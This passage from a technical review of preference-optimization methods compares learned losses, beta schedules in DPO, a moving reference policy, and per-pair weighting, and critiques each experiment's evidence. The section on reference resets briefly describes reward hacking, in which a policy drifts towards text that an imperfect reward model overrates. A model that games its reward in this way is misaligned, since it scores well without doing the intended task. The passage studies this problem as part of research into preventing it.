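In the published version, Alfano and colleagues dropped the learned dependence on training time and improved the fixed losses. Searches that keep the usual outer function, log sigma, always end up with a variant of CPO. Other searches learn the outer function as well. The table shows how each loss performs on the ant task, including on datasets other than the one used to find it. The last row shows the best of the three hand-set TA-MPO schedules.

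| Loss | Dataset used in the search | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO variant | Mixed quality | 3206 | 3153 | 1319 | −3967 |
| CPO variant | 10% flips | 3789 | 3210 | 3813 | 3279 |
| Learned outer function | Mixed quality | 3560 | 3627 | 3371 | 2681 |
| Learned outer function | 10% flips | 3861 | 3075 | 3724 | 1771 |
| Learned outer function | 30% flips | 3931 | 3244 | 3834 | 3417 |
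| TA-MPO, quadratic | None | 3625 | 3088 | 3443 | 1988 |

The fixed loss found with 30% of labels flipped beats TA-MPO in every column, by 306, 156, 391 and 1,429 points. Its lead on mixed-quality data is less than two standard errors, but the other three leads are clear. On clean data, it also scores higher than the learned loss that changes over training did in the first version.

(The CPO variant found with 10% flips may be less robust than it looks. Its reported scores at 20% and 30% flips are 3280 and 3279, with identical standard errors, so one entry may be a copying mistake.)

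Searching on noisier data worked surprisingly well. On the dataset with 10% flips, the loss found with 30% flips scores 3834, while the loss found on that dataset scores 3724. One possible reason is that losses sensitive to noise score poorly during a search on very noisy data, but score about as well as robust losses on cleaner data. The loss found with 10% flips is consistent with this explanation, since it does nearly as well as the other loss on clean data but drops to 1771 with 30% flips.

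Alfano and colleagues write that learning the outer function improves results in every setting, which is true if one takes the best loss in each column. In the two searches on the 10% dataset, however, the CPO variant scored 3813 and the more flexible loss scored 3724, so extra flexibility, like the clock, doesn't always help.

They also searched for losses to use after a separate SFT stage. On the dataset used in the search, these losses always did worse than the one-stage losses, probably because the search could no longer adjust the imitation term. On mixed-quality data, the best of them scored 3202, compared with 3627 for the best one-stage loss.

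### Pushing harder on pairs already won

The losses with a learned outer function all have a gradient that grows as the chosen run's lead over the rejected run increases, whereas the gradients of DPO, CPO and SimPO shrink once the chosen run is ahead. Alfano and colleagues summarize the learned losses' behavior as advice to "keep optimizing".

They give simplified formulas for two of these losses. Write m for the margin, log π(chosen) − log π(rejected). The loss found on mixed-quality data is roughly

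0.82 · log π(chosen) + 1.7m + 0.33m² + 0.36m³

and the one found with 30% flips is roughly

0.82 · log π(chosen) + max(1.39m², 0.12m)

Both expressions make sense only if training maximises them. The second also needs a correction because, as printed, it would reward the policy for making a negative margin more negative, which increases m². The functions in the search are non-decreasing, so they can't do this, and Alfano and colleagues describe this loss as using only imitation when the margin is negative. The square presumably applies only to positive margins.

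With that reading, the slopes of the comparison terms are as follows. A positive slope pushes the margin up.

| Margin | log sigma(m), as in CPO with beta = 1 | Found on mixed quality | Found with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 4.7 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

The learned losses differ mainly in how they treat negative margins, where the policy ranks a pair against its label. On mixed-quality data, nearly all the labels are correct, so the loss strongly corrects the policy on these pairs. When 30% of the labels are flipped, the label on such a pair may well be wrong, and only the imitation term trains the policy on it.

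This gives the noise-trained loss something like a schedule. Training starts from the original agent, which presumably assigns higher probability to its own runs than to the target agent's. A correctly labelled pair, in which the target agent's run is the chosen one, therefore starts with a negative margin, and only imitation acts on it. Once imitation has made the target agent's run more probable than the other, comparison also takes effect and grows stronger. TA-MPO goes through the same two phases but switches all pairs at once, at a preset time, whereas the noise-trained loss has a fixed objective under which each pair switches separately.

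How this loss copes with flipped pairs is less clear. Their chosen run comes from the original agent, so by the same reasoning the margin starts positive, and comparison pushes training in the wrong direction from the beginning. Correct labels are in the majority, and the experiments capped the size of the gradient, which may have kept the flipped pairs from dominating training. Alfano and colleagues don't analyse this.

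They tested the advice to keep optimising on its own with LPO, whose formula they give as

lambda · log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)

LPO's push stays constant as the margin grows. With 20% of labels flipped, LPO (2705) again scored higher than the two losses that stop comparing early, SLiC-HF (1964) and RRHF (749). This result doesn't show that the push should increase with the margin, as it does in the learned losses.

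### An odd result about imitation

For the CPO variants, Alfano and colleagues report that the search selected a low imitation weight and a high beta in noisy settings, and the opposite on mixed-quality data. They say this confirms their earlier observation that an imitation term protects against noise. The result seems to contradict that observation, since one would then expect the search to give imitation more weight when the labels are noisy.

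Judging by the scores, the description seems to have the two settings reversed. The CPO variant found on mixed-quality data falls to −3967 with 30% flips, close to the −3828 of SimPO, which has no imitation term. A loss made up mostly of imitation should have scored near SFT's 2049. So the variant found on mixed-quality data probably has the low imitation weight, and the conclusion about noise still holds.

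However, the weight on imitation is 0.82 in both of the simplified formulas above, although one comes from mixed-quality data and the other from data with heavy noise. When the search could reshape the comparison term, it adapted to noise by changing how that term treats negative margins, not by changing the weight on imitation.

### From robots to language models

Alfano and colleagues also tried their fixed learned losses on language models. The CPO variants performed much like CPO. The losses with a learned outer function, which had trained the best ant agents, did poorly, though the paper gives no scores for them.

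Part of the proposed explanation is that the ant's dataset covers most of the situations and actions the agent will encounter, while a language dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses. In the language case, training with a loss that keeps widening the preferred response's lead over the rejected one can overfit the model to the pairs in the dataset and change its behaviour on everything else.

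The search tested the losses only on log-probabilities between −14 and −8, the range in the ant experiments, so margins could not exceed 6. The learned functions are less regular outside that range because the search never tested them there. Language-model margins can be much larger. At a margin of 20, the simplified formula for mixed-quality data has a slope of about 447, compared with 3.4 at a margin of 1. If a training program applied the formula to whole responses, a few pairs that the model already ranks correctly would dominate the update.

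This failure weakens Alfano and colleagues' conclusion that every insight from the robots transfers to language models. It also means that TA-MPO is less closely linked to the learned losses than it first appears. They chose SimPO as its comparison term partly because SimPO continues to train on pairs whose chosen response is ahead, but SimPO's push still fades as the lead grows. TA-MPO adopted the search's plain imitation term and its advice not to stop early, but not the growing push that distinguishes the best learned losses.

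The first version of the paper had a more encouraging result on a language-model task, where a fixed learned loss reached 62% accuracy, against 57% for ORPO. However, Alfano and colleagues report no language-model test of a learned loss that changes over training. The evidence for such losses in preference training consists of the three robot comparisons in the first version.

A later revision of the paper dropped time-dependence and proposed a fixed loss, CoLPO. The version that Alfano and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 restored time-dependence as TA-MPO, with a schedule set by hand. Nobody seems to have used evolution strategies to choose the schedule. The sigmoid schedule has only two parameters, its midpoint and steepness, so the search would be far smaller than the ones on the ant. It would also show whether the best schedule on one dataset is still the best on another.

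Searching directly on language models would avoid having to transfer objectives from robots. DiscoPOP, an earlier project that Alfano and colleagues discuss, does this by asking a language model to write new loss functions as code and testing them on the final task. It looks for a replacement for the log-sigmoid in DPO, not for a schedule that changes the loss during training.

MetaPO (Li, Zhou and Zhao, 2026, *Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization*) is the closest thing to a learned, time-aware objective tested on language models, in this case models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It learns how much weight to give each pair from the history of that pair's margin, so the weights depend on feedback from training rather than on the number of steps taken. Li and colleagues report length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates 1.4 to 2.2 points above those of FocalPO,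 which sets weights by a fixed formula. They learn the weighting rule with gradients, the kind of method that failed to adapt to run length in the experiments of Jackson and colleagues. But their rule has only seven adjustable numbers, and it doesn't need a schedule for the whole run in advance, because each pair's margin history shows how training has gone so far.

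## Changing the strength and target of the reference penalty

DPO's loss has one adjustable number, beta, whereas the learned losses had hundreds. The simplest way to change DPO's objective during training is to change beta. A developer can also replace the reference policy, the model that the trained policy is penalized for moving away from. Both changes take a line or two of code, but their effects are hard to predict because beta does more than set the strength of the penalty.

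### Beta is also a step size

Kruzhilov points out that the beta in DPO's derivation is really a ratio:

beta = strength of the KL penalty / noise in the judges' choices

Noise here means how large a gap in reward has to be before judges reliably notice it. The usual derivation sets it to 1. Noisier judges imply a lower beta and therefore a larger target margin for the same data. This sounds backwards, but if judges are bad at noticing differences and still prefer one response 74% of the time, the real difference must be large. (This kind of noise mostly affects close calls, unlike labels that flip at a fixed rate.)

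Beta also multiplies the gradient. The table shows how strongly DPO pushes up the margin of a pair at two values of beta.

| Margin | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.01 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.0055 | 16 times weaker |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 10 times weaker |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0045 | 2.6 times weaker |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 | 5.6 times stronger |

A beta schedule is therefore partly a learning-rate schedule. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW cancel much of the overall drop in gradient size when beta is lowered, but the relative weight of different pairs still changes. A pair with a margin of −20 gets 7.4 times the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of 20 when beta is 0.1, but only 1.2 times when beta is 0.01. Lowering beta spreads training more evenly over the pairs, which should reduce the extra influence of flipped labels on a model that already ranks most pairs correctly.

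Because of the step-size effect, a lower beta doesn't always let the policy move further from the reference. Kruzhilov explains this with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance, tau. The tolerance stands for everything that ends learning in practice, such as random noise in the updates, a falling learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting the gradient equal to tau gives the margin at which the pair stops moving:

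final margin = log(beta/tau − 1) / beta

DPO's gradient starts at beta/2. If beta is below 2·tau, the gradient is below the tolerance tau from the start and the policy barely moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As beta rises above 2·tau, the final margin grows, peaks at a beta of about 4.6·tau, and then shrinks.

Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain gradient descent, a fixed learning rate and five seeds per setting. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token with beta at 0.002 and 0.54 with beta at 0.01. At much smaller values of beta, it stayed close to zero. Kruzhilov estimated from these runs that tau is about 0.0006, so the dead zone ends at 0.0012 and the peak is near 0.0028. The formula fits the same runs well, but that isn't an independent test of it. With AdamW, the updates weaken in the same way only when beta is very small.

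A changing beta also makes the loss curve misleading. If a pair has a margin of 20 and beta drops from 0.1 to 0.05, its loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31 although the model hasn't changed. Conversely, Kruzhilov found that runs with different betas can have nearly identical loss curves while their KL divergences differ several-fold. The proposed remedy is a rescaled loss with the same optimum as DPO, in which beta no longer directly affects the size of the updates, so an experiment could change beta without also changing the step size.

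### More pressure or less?

Researchers don't agree on what raising beta does. In the derivation, a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference, and Wu and colleagues describe low values as aggressive and high values as conservative. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, treats a larger beta as more "alignment pressure". Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, warn that a large beta can move the policy too far from the reference.

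Kruzhilov's curve can reconcile these views, since raising beta makes the policy move further until beta reaches the peak, and less far after that. The peak's location depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of the run, so advice to start with a high or low beta doesn't transfer easily between setups. Real runs can also depart from the curve. When Pollanen trained Mistral-7B at 13 values of beta, the final margin rose from 1.4 at 0.0005 to 7.3 at 0.008, fell to 4.5 at 0.012 and was back up to 8.3 at 0.1.

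### Two rules that pull in opposite directions

Wu and colleagues designed beta-DPO after finding that the best beta depends on the data. They used two versions of HH-RLHF with the same chosen responses. One kept the original rejected responses, which are often close in quality to the chosen ones, and the other replaced them with the output of a small SFT model, which widened the quality gap. On the original pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with a large gap, raising beta tended to help.

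Wu and colleagues call the close pairs high-quality data because they carry more information. But since both versions have the same chosen responses, the experiment doesn't show how to set beta when the chosen response is poor, as in the four-minute egg pair, where both answers are bad regardless of the gap between them.

The rule raises beta for batches with larger margins than usual and lowers it for the others. The full method also leaves out 20% of each batch, mainly pairs with unusually high or low margins. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the chosen response in HH-RLHF.

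| Method | 410M parameters | 2.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Changing beta only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both (beta-DPO) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Changing beta accounts for only part of the improvement. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate by 0.7 points, out of a total gain of 5.9.

Setting beta separately for each pair by the same formula worked badly. On a mixture with 40% large-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for DPO, 34.9% for the batch rule and 16.8% for the per-pair rule. Wu and colleagues found that the per-pair rule spreads the margins further apart, because pairs with extreme margins get extreme betas.

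Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, nevertheless set beta for each pair, using a different rule called epsilon-DPO. It estimates whether a slightly looser or tighter leash would help the policy to separate the two responses:

1. **Estimate two nearby policies.** Exaggerating the difference between the policy's and the reference's token scores by a small fraction, epsilon, approximates a policy trained with a lower beta. Shrinking the difference by the same fraction approximates one trained with a higher beta. DPO already computes both sets of scores, so this needs no extra passes through the models.
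2. **Choose a beta for the pair.** If the lower-beta policy favours the chosen response more and the higher-beta policy favours it less, the pair uses beta/(1 + epsilon). If the pattern is reversed, it uses beta/(1 − epsilon). Otherwise beta stays the same.
3. **Carry the average forward.** The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting beta for the next step.

The differences between pairs are tiny when epsilon is small, but the third step lets them add up. Suppose epsilon is 0.01 and 60% of pairs get a lower beta while 40% get a higher one. Each update then lowers the starting beta by only 0.19%, but 400 updates cut it by more than half.

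Epsilon-DPO tends to lower beta where beta-DPO raises it. For a small epsilon, the test in the second step compares the pair's margin with a correction for how far the policy's token predictions have moved along each response. If the corrections for the two responses are similar, a positive margin leads to a lower beta and a negative margin to a higher one. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in trained models, where the pairs that met the test for a higher beta had smaller margins on average. They consider these pairs confusing and think they should get a stronger training signal. If some labels are flipped, this could strengthen the signal from wrong labels, because a good model gives many of the flipped pairs negative margins.

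Both groups report gains over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, beta-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model from 40.4% to 43.4%. Epsilon-DPO reached 46.4%, and on an instruction-tuned Mistral model it reached 35.6% against DPO's 26.8%. Lee and colleagues took the scores of the competing methods from earlier papers, so small differences in setup could affect the comparison. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, epsilon-DPO's gain on Mistral was only 0.9 points, and SimPO and CPO both scored higher than epsilon-DPO.

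Qu and colleagues trained beta-DPO and epsilon-DPO alongside their own method, LSC-DPO, on models that had just been through SFT. On Llama3-8B, the length-corrected win rates were 16.6% for beta-DPO, 19.2% for DPO and 19.6% for epsilon-DPO. On Qwen3-8B, they were 16.4%, 17.2% and 19.4%, respectively. The researchers had an interest in LSC-DPO winning, but not in how the other three methods ranked. Their results suggest that the benefit of beta-DPO depends on the setup, and are slightly more favourable to epsilon-DPO.

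### Feedback against a clock

LSC-DPO adjusts beta to keep beta · margin near a chosen target. After each batch, it applies the rule

next beta = beta · e^(−eta · (beta · m − target))

where m is the batch's average margin and eta controls how quickly beta responds. Suppose beta is 0.01, m is 60, the target is 0.4 and eta is 0.1. Then beta · m is 0.6, which is too high, and the rule lowers beta by 2%. If m stayed at 60, beta would settle at 0.4/60, or 0.0067.

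Qu and colleagues prove that small deviations from the target die out if eta times the target is between 0 and 2. With a target of 0.4, this condition holds when eta is between 0 and 5. In their tests, eta values between 0.3 and 1 tracked the target well, a value of 5 caused large fluctuations, and a value of 8 failed.

LSC-DPO's rule lowers beta to stop the factor sigma(−beta · margin) in DPO's gradient from fading as the margins grow. With a target of 0.4, this factor stays at about 0.40. But the gradient is also multiplied by beta. In the example, plain DPO pushes the margin with strength 0.0035, while LSC-DPO, once it has settled, pushes with strength 0.0027. In the real runs, too, the average gradient norm after the rule took effect at step 84 was lower with LSC-DPO (73) than with DPO (90). So the rule doesn't simply make training push harder, and it probably changes the balance between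 pairs more than the total push, especially under AdamW.

The adjustment also seems to have been modest. The loss curvature that Qu and colleagues report implies that the sigma factor averaged roughly 0.42 with LSC-DPO and 0.39 with DPO during this period.

They then compared LSC-DPO, which adjusts beta using feedback, with schedules set in advance. Each schedule started and ended at the same beta values as the LSC-DPO run. The linear schedule changed beta by equal amounts, the exponential schedule changed it by equal percentages, and the cosine schedule changed it slowly at the start and end and faster in the middle. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama3-8B.

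| How beta changes | Length-corrected | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| Cosine schedule | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Linear schedule | 19.7% | 18.4% |
| Exponential schedule | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| Feedback (LSC-DPO) | 22.7% | 21.1% |

This is the most direct comparison so far between changing beta on a preset schedule and adjusting it by feedback, and feedback did better. The schedules hardly improved on a fixed beta. But sampling error alone could explain a good part of the 2.6-point gap in plain win rate between feedback and the best schedule, since the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points if the scores are independent. The linear and cosine schedules have the same endpoints and the same average beta, yet they differ by 0.6 points on the length-corrected measure, which suggests that differences of this size may not mean much.

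The comparison also doesn't show why feedback did better. The schedules began changing beta at the first step, whereas LSC-DPO held it constant until step 84, so the methods differed in the values beta took as well as in how those values were chosen. A cleaner test would record beta at every step of an LSC-DPO run and replay the same values in a new run with the data in a different order. If the replay also scored 22.7%, the benefit would come from the sequence of beta values, which a fixed schedule could reproduce without feedback.

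A lower fixed beta is another missing control. Qu and colleagues varied the starting value and got these length-corrected win rates.

| Starting beta | DPO | Epsilon-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 19.6% | 22.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.8 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 15.2% |

DPO improves every time beta gets smaller, and 0.01 is the smallest value in the table, so a fixed beta of 0.005 might have closed some of the gap. If the schedules ended well below 0.01, their modest results are evidence against this, though inconclusive.

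Feedback helps most clearly when beta starts at a bad value. At 0.1, the default in the original DPO work, LSC-DPO scores more than twice as high as DPO. The starting value still matters, because runs that start with a large beta finish as much as 7.5 points behind, even though the rule eventually brings them to similar values of sigma(−beta · margin).

Qu and colleagues suspected that the problem arose in the early steps, when a large beta makes this factor fall quickly. For each run, they added up how far the factor had fallen short of its value in the run that started with a beta of 0.01, then lowered the target for the remaining steps to compensate. For a starting beta of 0.3, this lowered the target from 0.4 to 0.333, and the win rate rose from 15.3% to 20.4%. The loss in win rate from a poor starting beta can therefore be at least partly recovered within the same run.

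All these scores depend on the judge. Qu and colleagues also scored models released by the SimPO researchers on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4.1 as the judge because the original judge was no longer available. The SFT model scored 26.4%, higher than every model with further preference training. CPO was second with 22.4%, SimPO scored 20.1%, and DPO scored 16.3%. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main comparison for this reason. A gain of two or three points on AlpacaEval is much less impressive when a different benchmark and judge can rank all the preference losses below plain SFT.

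### Starting high and coming down

In the path test, Pollanen checked whether a model recovers after training with a larger beta. Pollanen trained one set of Mistral-7B models for 200 steps with beta at 0.01, and another set for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Pollanen repeated the experiment with five seeds.

The ability score was a model's log-probability per token for the correct answer minus that for the wrong answer, on a few fixed questions. A negative score means the wrong answer had the higher log-probability per token.

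| Questions | 0.01 throughout | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that a larger beta causes losses that remain after beta comes down, and advises against schedules that start high. The experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because the models that started at 0.02 also trained for twice as long, on 1,600 pairs instead of 800. The test didn't include a run of 400 steps at 0.01, which would have shown whether the extra training alone did the damage.

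The logic score is also fragile because it averages only three questions (two syllogisms and an ordering problem). In a separate run with beta at 0.01, the questions scored −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so a single syllogism kept the average above zero. That run averaged +0.04, compared with +0.29 over the five seeds in the path test, so the score can vary considerably between runs with the same settings. All five seeds got worse on the longer path, but a rank-based test gives a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs.

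Pollanen didn't test a rising schedule, and the stages switched abruptly between only two values of beta. So the result is a reason to run the missing control, but it provides little evidence about a beta that falls smoothly within a run of fixed length.

Pollanen also found that, across the 13 values of beta on LLaMA-2-7B, models with a larger final preference margin did worse on the logic questions, with a correlation of −0.91. This correlation is based on the same three questions, so it needs confirmation. It matters for feedback rules because beta-DPO and LSC-DPO both use the margin as feedback, and neither can distinguish a margin that reflects better answers from one that comes with worse reasoning.

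### Moving the reference

TR-DPO (Gorbatovski et al.) keeps beta fixed and updates the reference policy. The hard version copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals, and the soft version moves the reference's weights part of the way towards the policy's at each update. In both versions, the model can keep changing without its margins growing so large that the gradient vanishes.

In theory, repeatedly replacing the reference weakens the penalty in a predictable way. If the original model assigns two responses equal probability, their rewards differ by 2.2, and beta is 1, the best policy gives odds of 9:1 in favor of the higher-reward response. With this policy as the new reference, the next round's best policy gives odds of 81:1, and after another round the odds are 729:1. In general, i rounds with the same beta lead to the same best policy as one round with beta/i and the original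 reference.

For DPO, each round can therefore add another full target to the margin, measured from the original model. In the earlier example with a true preference of 90% and 20% flips, label noise cut the target from 22 to 10.5. Two rounds would bring the total to 21, almost what clean labels would give. But this assumes many labels for similar pairs. If the model memorises individual labels, each extra round can also make it more confident in the wrong ones.

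The results for TR-DPO are mixed. In the scores Lee and colleagues collected for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, the hard version raised the plain AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 37.9% to 47.2%, but raised the length-corrected rate only from 40.3% to 42.8%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from longer answers. The soft version had a plain win rate of 46.8% and a length-corrected rate of 43.5%. Lee and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with four values of beta and found that TR-DPO moved further from the original model than epsilon-DPO to reach the same win rate.

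A related method, sDPO, divides the preference dataset into parts and trains on them in turn, using the policy from each part as the reference for the next. The reference has never been trained on the pairs in the current part, whereas in TR-DPO with repeated passes over the same data, it may have been. The margin for a new pair still starts at zero, but the model may already have learned something relevant from earlier parts.

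When labels are noisy, a moving reference can carry mistakes from one round to the next. Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO in three rounds, using the policy from each round as the reference for the next. After each round, the policy generated new responses, a reward model labelled them, and Fu and Xue flipped a share of the labels. They also tried a merged reference, which averages the weights of all the earlier policies in learned proportions. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's output to the SFT model's.

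| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 3, latest policy as reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With clean labels, three rounds beat one by 5.7 points. The extra rounds barely help when 30% of labels are flipped, and they hurt performance once most labels are wrong. The merged reference does better in every row, but its advantage is already 6.9 points with no flipped labels, so most of it probably isn't specific to label noise.

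The experiment also has no version that generates new pairs but keeps the original reference, so it can't separate the effect of moving the reference from the effect of the new data in each round. In the same study, with 10% flips, sDPO won 61.8% of the time, close to the 61.5% for ordinary multi-round DPO after its second round. rDPO, a fixed noise correction, reached 65.9%, so correcting the loss for noise helped more than moving the reference in the usual way, but less than merging.

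### A falling penalty and a moving reference

If i rounds with a moving reference have the same ideal policy as one round with beta/i, moving the reference may have no advantage over keeping it fixed and lowering beta. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this in full RLHF, with a reward model and new responses throughout training. The experiments used a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

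The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model, in place of human judges, labelled the training data and scored the results. The table shows how often this reward model scored the trained model's summary above a human-written reference.

| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, original reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
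| Qwen 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference to the current policy gave GRPO large gains on three of the four models, while the same idea made little difference to DPO.

On the smaller Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference and lowered the KL penalty to beta/2 in the second period, beta/3 in the third and so on. This schedule clearly beat a constant penalty but didn't match resetting the reference. A constant penalty that was weak from the start didn't match the resets either, at any strength they tried.

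The two approaches can differ because training doesn't go straight to the ideal policy. A weaker penalty around the original model lets the policy move in any direction, including towards text that the reward model scores too highly. A reset instead keeps the policy close to where it was at the time of the reset. Ackermann and colleagues add that long training between resets leads to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights don't alter the reward much and the reward model is more accurate. In their runs, the gradient's size jumped after each reset and then fell, and the reward model's errors fell with it.

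They suggest that TR-DPO gains so little because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. If so, the success of resets in RLHF is weak evidence for moving the reference when training on a fixed set of pairs. The advantage of resets also depends on the task. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, resets had win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with three sizes of Qwen model, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed reference.

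## Changing which examples count, and when

A loss can keep the same terms while the weights on its pairs change. For example, a training program might give a suspicious pair a weight of 1 early in the run and 0.2 later, while a trusted pair keeps a weight of 1. Under the frozen-weights test, this changes the objective, because the two pairs' gradients don't scale by the same factor. The objective stays fixed if each weight depends only on the pair and its current margin.

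Reordering the data has a similar effect, even in a single pass where every pair appears once. Most runs lower the learning rate during training. If it follows a cosine curve from its peak to zero, the first half of the steps gets 82% of the learning rate summed over all steps. Sorting from easy to hard therefore gives the average pair in the easy half about 4.5 times the weight of the average pair in the hard half. Sorting isn't exactly equivalent to weighting, because the model has already learned from the easy pairs when it reaches the hard ones, and fewer later updates can overwrite what it learns from the hard ones.

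Researchers have tried a range of designs. SamS, by Huang and colleagues, chooses pairs within each batch. Gamma-PO, from *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), gives each pair its own target margin. MixDPO, from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), trains on easy pairs first and sends the hardest ones to an imitation loss. PACMR-DPO, from the paper on flipped labels by Qu and colleagues, learns a weighting function alongside the model.

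| Method | Signal | What it changes | Carried over from earlier steps | Flipped labels in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamS | The model's internal state | Which 32 of 64 pairs in a batch count | A trained scheduler | 20% |
| gamma-PO | Current reward gap | Target margin of each pair | Nothing | 10% and 20% |
| MixDPO | Ratings supplied with the data | Order, and the loss for the last pairs | Nothing, but the order follows a clock | None |
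| PACMR-DPO | Implicit rewards of both responses | Weight of each pair | A trained weighting network | 20%, 30% and 40% |

The gamma-PO objective is fixed under the frozen-weights test if it is defined over batches, because the model and the batch determine every target. The other three objectives change during training.

### Choosing half of each batch

SamS adds a small scheduler network to ordinary DPO. At each step, the policy processes 64 pairs, and the scheduler uses the policy's hidden states for each pair to predict how useful the pair would be. The policy then updates on the 32 pairs with the highest predictions. A second network estimates the scheduler's likely error and adds a bonus to uncertain pairs, so that the scheduler doesn't keep choosing the same kind of pair.

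The scheduler learns from a score with two parts. The first is computed for each pair and is higher when the pair's margin is larger or the policy assigns the chosen response a low probability. The second measures whether the policy improved from one batch to the next by comparing the sum of e^loss on the two batches. Training runs the next batch through the model anyway, so this comparison needs no extra pass.

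For DPO, e^loss equals 1 + e^(−beta · margin), so the pairs that the policy ranks against their labels dominate the sum. With beta = 0.1, a pair with a margin of −20 contributes 8.4 and a pair with a margin of 20 contributes 1.1. Suppose one batch contains 13 flipped pairs with a margin of −20, the next contains 16, and every other pair in both batches has a margin of 20. The score then shows a 12% decline, even though the policy hasn't changed. Swings of that size are routine with 20% flips, so the scheduler has to learn from a very noisy signal.

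The scheduler seems to learn something anyway. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, SamS had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 33.6%, compared with 26.8% for DPO and 25.2% for DPO on a random half of each batch, so the gain doesn't come simply from using fewer pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, SamS reached a test accuracy of about 64% on HH-RLHF and 68% on SHP, compared with 58% and 64% for DPO. Its lead was smaller on the original labels, at 2.8 and 2.4 points, as one would expect if the scheduler avoids flipped pairs.

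It is a separate question whether the choice of examples has to change during training. Huang and colleagues compared SamS with Selective DPO, which measures the difficulty of every pair with separately trained models and keeps the same easiest half throughout training.

| Method, on instruction-tuned Llama 3 | Length-corrected | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| DPO on a random half of each batch | 37.5% | 36.2% |
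| Selective DPO | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| SamS | 42.2% | 40.5% |
| Selective DPO, then SamS | 46.5% | 44.0% |

Selective DPO, which filters the data once before training, did as well as SamS, which chooses examples at every step. The advantage of SamS here is that it took 2.4 hours of computation, while Selective DPO took more than 6. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but attributing that gain to SamS's scheduler would require comparison with a run that applied Selective DPO and then dropped pairs at random.

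### A different target for each pair

SimPO subtracts the same target, gamma, from every pair's reward gap. Gamma-PO raises the target for pairs with a large gap and lowers it for pairs with a small or negative gap, with a penalty that keeps the targets from spreading too far apart. A higher target gives a pair more weight in training, so the method shifts weight towards pairs that the model already ranks clearly in line with their labels.

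It is easy to overestimate how much effort gamma-PO shifts. Suppose the standard target is 1 and gamma-PO moves it to 0.8 or 1.2. These targets are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| Reward gap | Push with a target of 1 | New target | New push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.982 | 0.8 | 0.978 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.8 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 1.2 | 0.142 |

The ambiguous pair still gets almost five times the weight of the clear one. The weight on the pair with a gap of −3 hardly changes, because the logistic function is already close to its maximum there. A pair with a flipped label would end up at that gap once the model is reasonably accurate.

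Sun and colleagues argue that gamma-PO amounts to label smoothing with a separate flip rate for each pair, higher for small gaps. They compare it with the soft-label formula of cDPO, which they call rDPO. The derivation assumes that the change in the target is much smaller than the gap, but this fails for pairs with a gap near zero, which are the ones they want to smooth. Their formula also gives a negative flip rate whenever the gap is positive and the target is below the standard target.

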